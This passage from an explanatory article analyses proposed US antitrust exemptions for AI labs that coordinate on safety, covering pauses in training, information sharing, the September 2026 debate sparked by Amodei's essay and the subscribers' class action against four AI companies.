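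No one will trust a pause without commitments, notification and checks, but these are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors. A vaguer pause would be legally safer but much less likely to work. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab did so.

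Under the Senate bill, the two labs could write to the head of the Antitrust Division and stop training the same day. If a subscriber sued, the labs would have to prove that they had paused only to reduce the biological risk. An email from a finance director welcoming the savings on computing could be used as evidence of another motive.

The scope of the pause would also be evidence of its purpose. A fault in how models answer biology questions might justify delaying a release until it is fixed, but it would be a weaker reason to stop all training, including for models that translate documents.

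Latta's amendment protects a training pause less securely. It exempts the exchange of information to coordinate strategies, but does not expressly exempt the resulting agreement. The notice must describe a "proposed coordinated delay or limitation", so Latta probably meant to cover the delay itself, but a plaintiff would argue that the amendment does not.

Both texts would also cover cooperation to limit "testing, or evaluation". Labs could use this to suspend hacking exercises like OpenAI's until they had better containment. They might also agree to drop a safety test that they considered too dangerous but that outsiders needed.

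A law requiring every lab to stop at a specified level of capability would avoid most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring with each other. He calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The dispute in September 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on September 12, 2026 that proposed evaluators inside labs and also asked AI companies to slow down. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on development. According to Holland & Knight, these could include limits on computing power and checkpoints that a model must pass before its developer continues.

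Amodei suggested that the US government mediate these discussions or at least permit them. If it did not take part, he said, it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But his larger plan would also require labs to promise to observe the limits, and his essay acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. No official can waive the Sherman Act, although the government could try to use the Defense Production Act.

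Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day. Altman also welcomed federal safety requirements. In his view, OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption. That is probably right about work a lab can do alone, such as admitting independent evaluators, but it does not settle whether rivals may limit their training together.

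Smaller companies soon objected. On September 13, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the plan as another attempt by large companies to shape regulation. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in stopping them, but the objection is reasonable because the largest labs could choose a checkpoint that they have the resources to pass and a smaller developer does not.

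FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had a similar concern. On September 15, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". He thought regulation would create barriers to entry and protect established companies from competition. He was giving his personal opinion, and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

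His suspicion is a good reason to examine who would gain from an exemption. It is less relevant to the lab's prompts, because helping a rival repair its model does not keep anyone out of the market.

On September 17, Woodward offered meetings at the Justice Department. The same day, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The idea therefore predated Amodei's essay, although the essay drew far more attention to it.

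#### The class action of September 18

Four subscribers filed the class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI the next day in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly through their public statements on September 12, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

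Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case is therefore about who should impose limits as well as whether subscribers lost money.

The subscribers must first show an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff has needed to allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Several chief executives publicly endorsed the same plan within a day, which is stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone. However, support for a general aim is not obviously a promise to stop any particular work. The public statements set no common date or limit on computing power that a court could enforce or a customer could measure.

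The Senate bill would not necessarily have protected the companies if they had made an agreement that day, because they would have needed to notify the Antitrust Division beforehand. Posting their support on social media would not have counted as notice. If there was no agreement, they did not need an exemption.

### An exemption, guidance or neither?

The main argument for an exemption is that only a statute can bind private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. Felstead thinks a lab's lawyers could reasonably advise against a pause even if the lab might win in court, because the lab could spend years in litigation and face claims for triple damages. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion, and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

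The history of cyber threats partly supports him, since Congress passed the 2015 Act even though the agencies had already issued their 2014 statement. But the Act did not let companies agree to withhold their products, so it is a much better precedent for sharing the prompts than for pausing training.

Supporters of guidance think the agencies can provide enough certainty without Congress. In May 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to include a safe harbor for AI safety and security in their new guidelines. It also wanted them to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover other information the Frontier Model Forum wants to exchange, such as prompts that bypass safeguards and signs that someone has tampered with training data.

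The institute recommended a narrow safe harbor, citing a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. His version would exclude plain agreements on prices, output, wages or customers, and exchanges of sensitive information the collaboration does not need. That safe harbor would probably protect the lab's prompts but not an agreement to pause training.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One worried that rules written by Congress would soon become obsolete, whereas agencies can amend guidance more easily. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. One expert was willing to consider an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The survey quotes individual answers without giving exact numbers, so it doesn't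 show how common each view is among antitrust lawyers.

The agencies can easily amend guidance, but they can also easily withdraw it, as they did with their collaboration guidelines in 2024. Guidance also cannot create an exemption, a point Mondaq draws from the FTC's January 2025 statement on workers who organise for better pay. The FTC could explain how it read an existing exemption for labour, but no such exemption exists for AI safety.

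Others think AI companies need neither an exemption nor special guidance. Former FTC chair Lina Khan wrote that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, argued that companies do not have to coordinate to make their products safe. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". One expert in the Chamber's survey preferred rules that the government imposes before companies release their models.

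Kanter's argument works well for a fault that each lab can find and repair in its own model, but it does not fully address Amodei's fear that a lab that slows down alone will lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Government rules could solve that problem without letting competitors write the terms, but Congress has not passed them. Until it does, refusing any exemption leaves some risk that labs will race when all of them would prefer to slow down, and granting one creates some risk that they will use safety to protect their profits.

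### Sharing facts and limiting output

Some of this disagreement comes from treating safety warnings and agreements to delay as the same kind of cooperation. If the lab warns its rival about a prompt, the rival can repair its model, delay its launch or do nothing, and the two companies still compete. If they agree to delay, customers lose the benefit of that competition for as long as the agreement lasts, even if the delay is justified.

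The two texts reflect the difference by requiring notice only for delays, but they put weaker limits on delays than on information sharing. Congress would do better to separate the two exemptions. It could pass the information clause with the longer list of prohibited exchanges from the 2015 Act. That clause would let labs send urgent warnings, and a mistake would usually do limited harm to competition.

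For agreements to delay, the Defense Production Act is a better model than the 2015 Act because it has officials decide whether a restriction is necessary before it takes effect. A lab that needed to act immediately could still stop its own work without approval. Officials could also approve a general plan in advance, such as Alaga and Schuett's system of tests and pauses, so labs would not have to wait months for approval after a model failed.

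Some exchanges fall between the two. A lab may need to tell an evaluator that it has postponed a release, so that the evaluator can repeat a test. It should be able to report its own decision without promising to wait for a rival. But if the evaluator tells the rival and relays its reply, the labs may have made an agreement without speaking to each other.

### Where the texts and the lawsuit stood in December 2026

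Neither exemption was law in early December. The House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, but the Senate had not passed its own version. It is unclear whether the House adopted Latta's amendment. Even if it did, the amendment could take effect only if both chambers kept it in the final bill and the bill became law.

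In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the final text could appear within days. Congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures on the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It did not settle whether they would also include an antitrust exemption.

The same negotiations affect the 2015 Act. The House bill would extend it to 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the extension. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Both AI texts take their definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 Act. Courts would probably continue to apply those definitions if the Act lapsed,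 but Congress could remove any doubt by copying them into the new law.

Like Cruz's bill, the Schiff-Banks bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Schiff will then be in the majority party, which could help him if he reintroduces it. But Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised closer oversight of technology companies, so they might ask harder questions about a new version's secret notices and lack of a time limit.

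The class action has probably not progressed far, since federal courts often take many months to decide whether an antitrust case of this size may continue. If the judge allows it to proceed, the subscribers can ask for the companies' private messages about slowing down, which could show whether the chief executives agreed to anything beyond what they posted.
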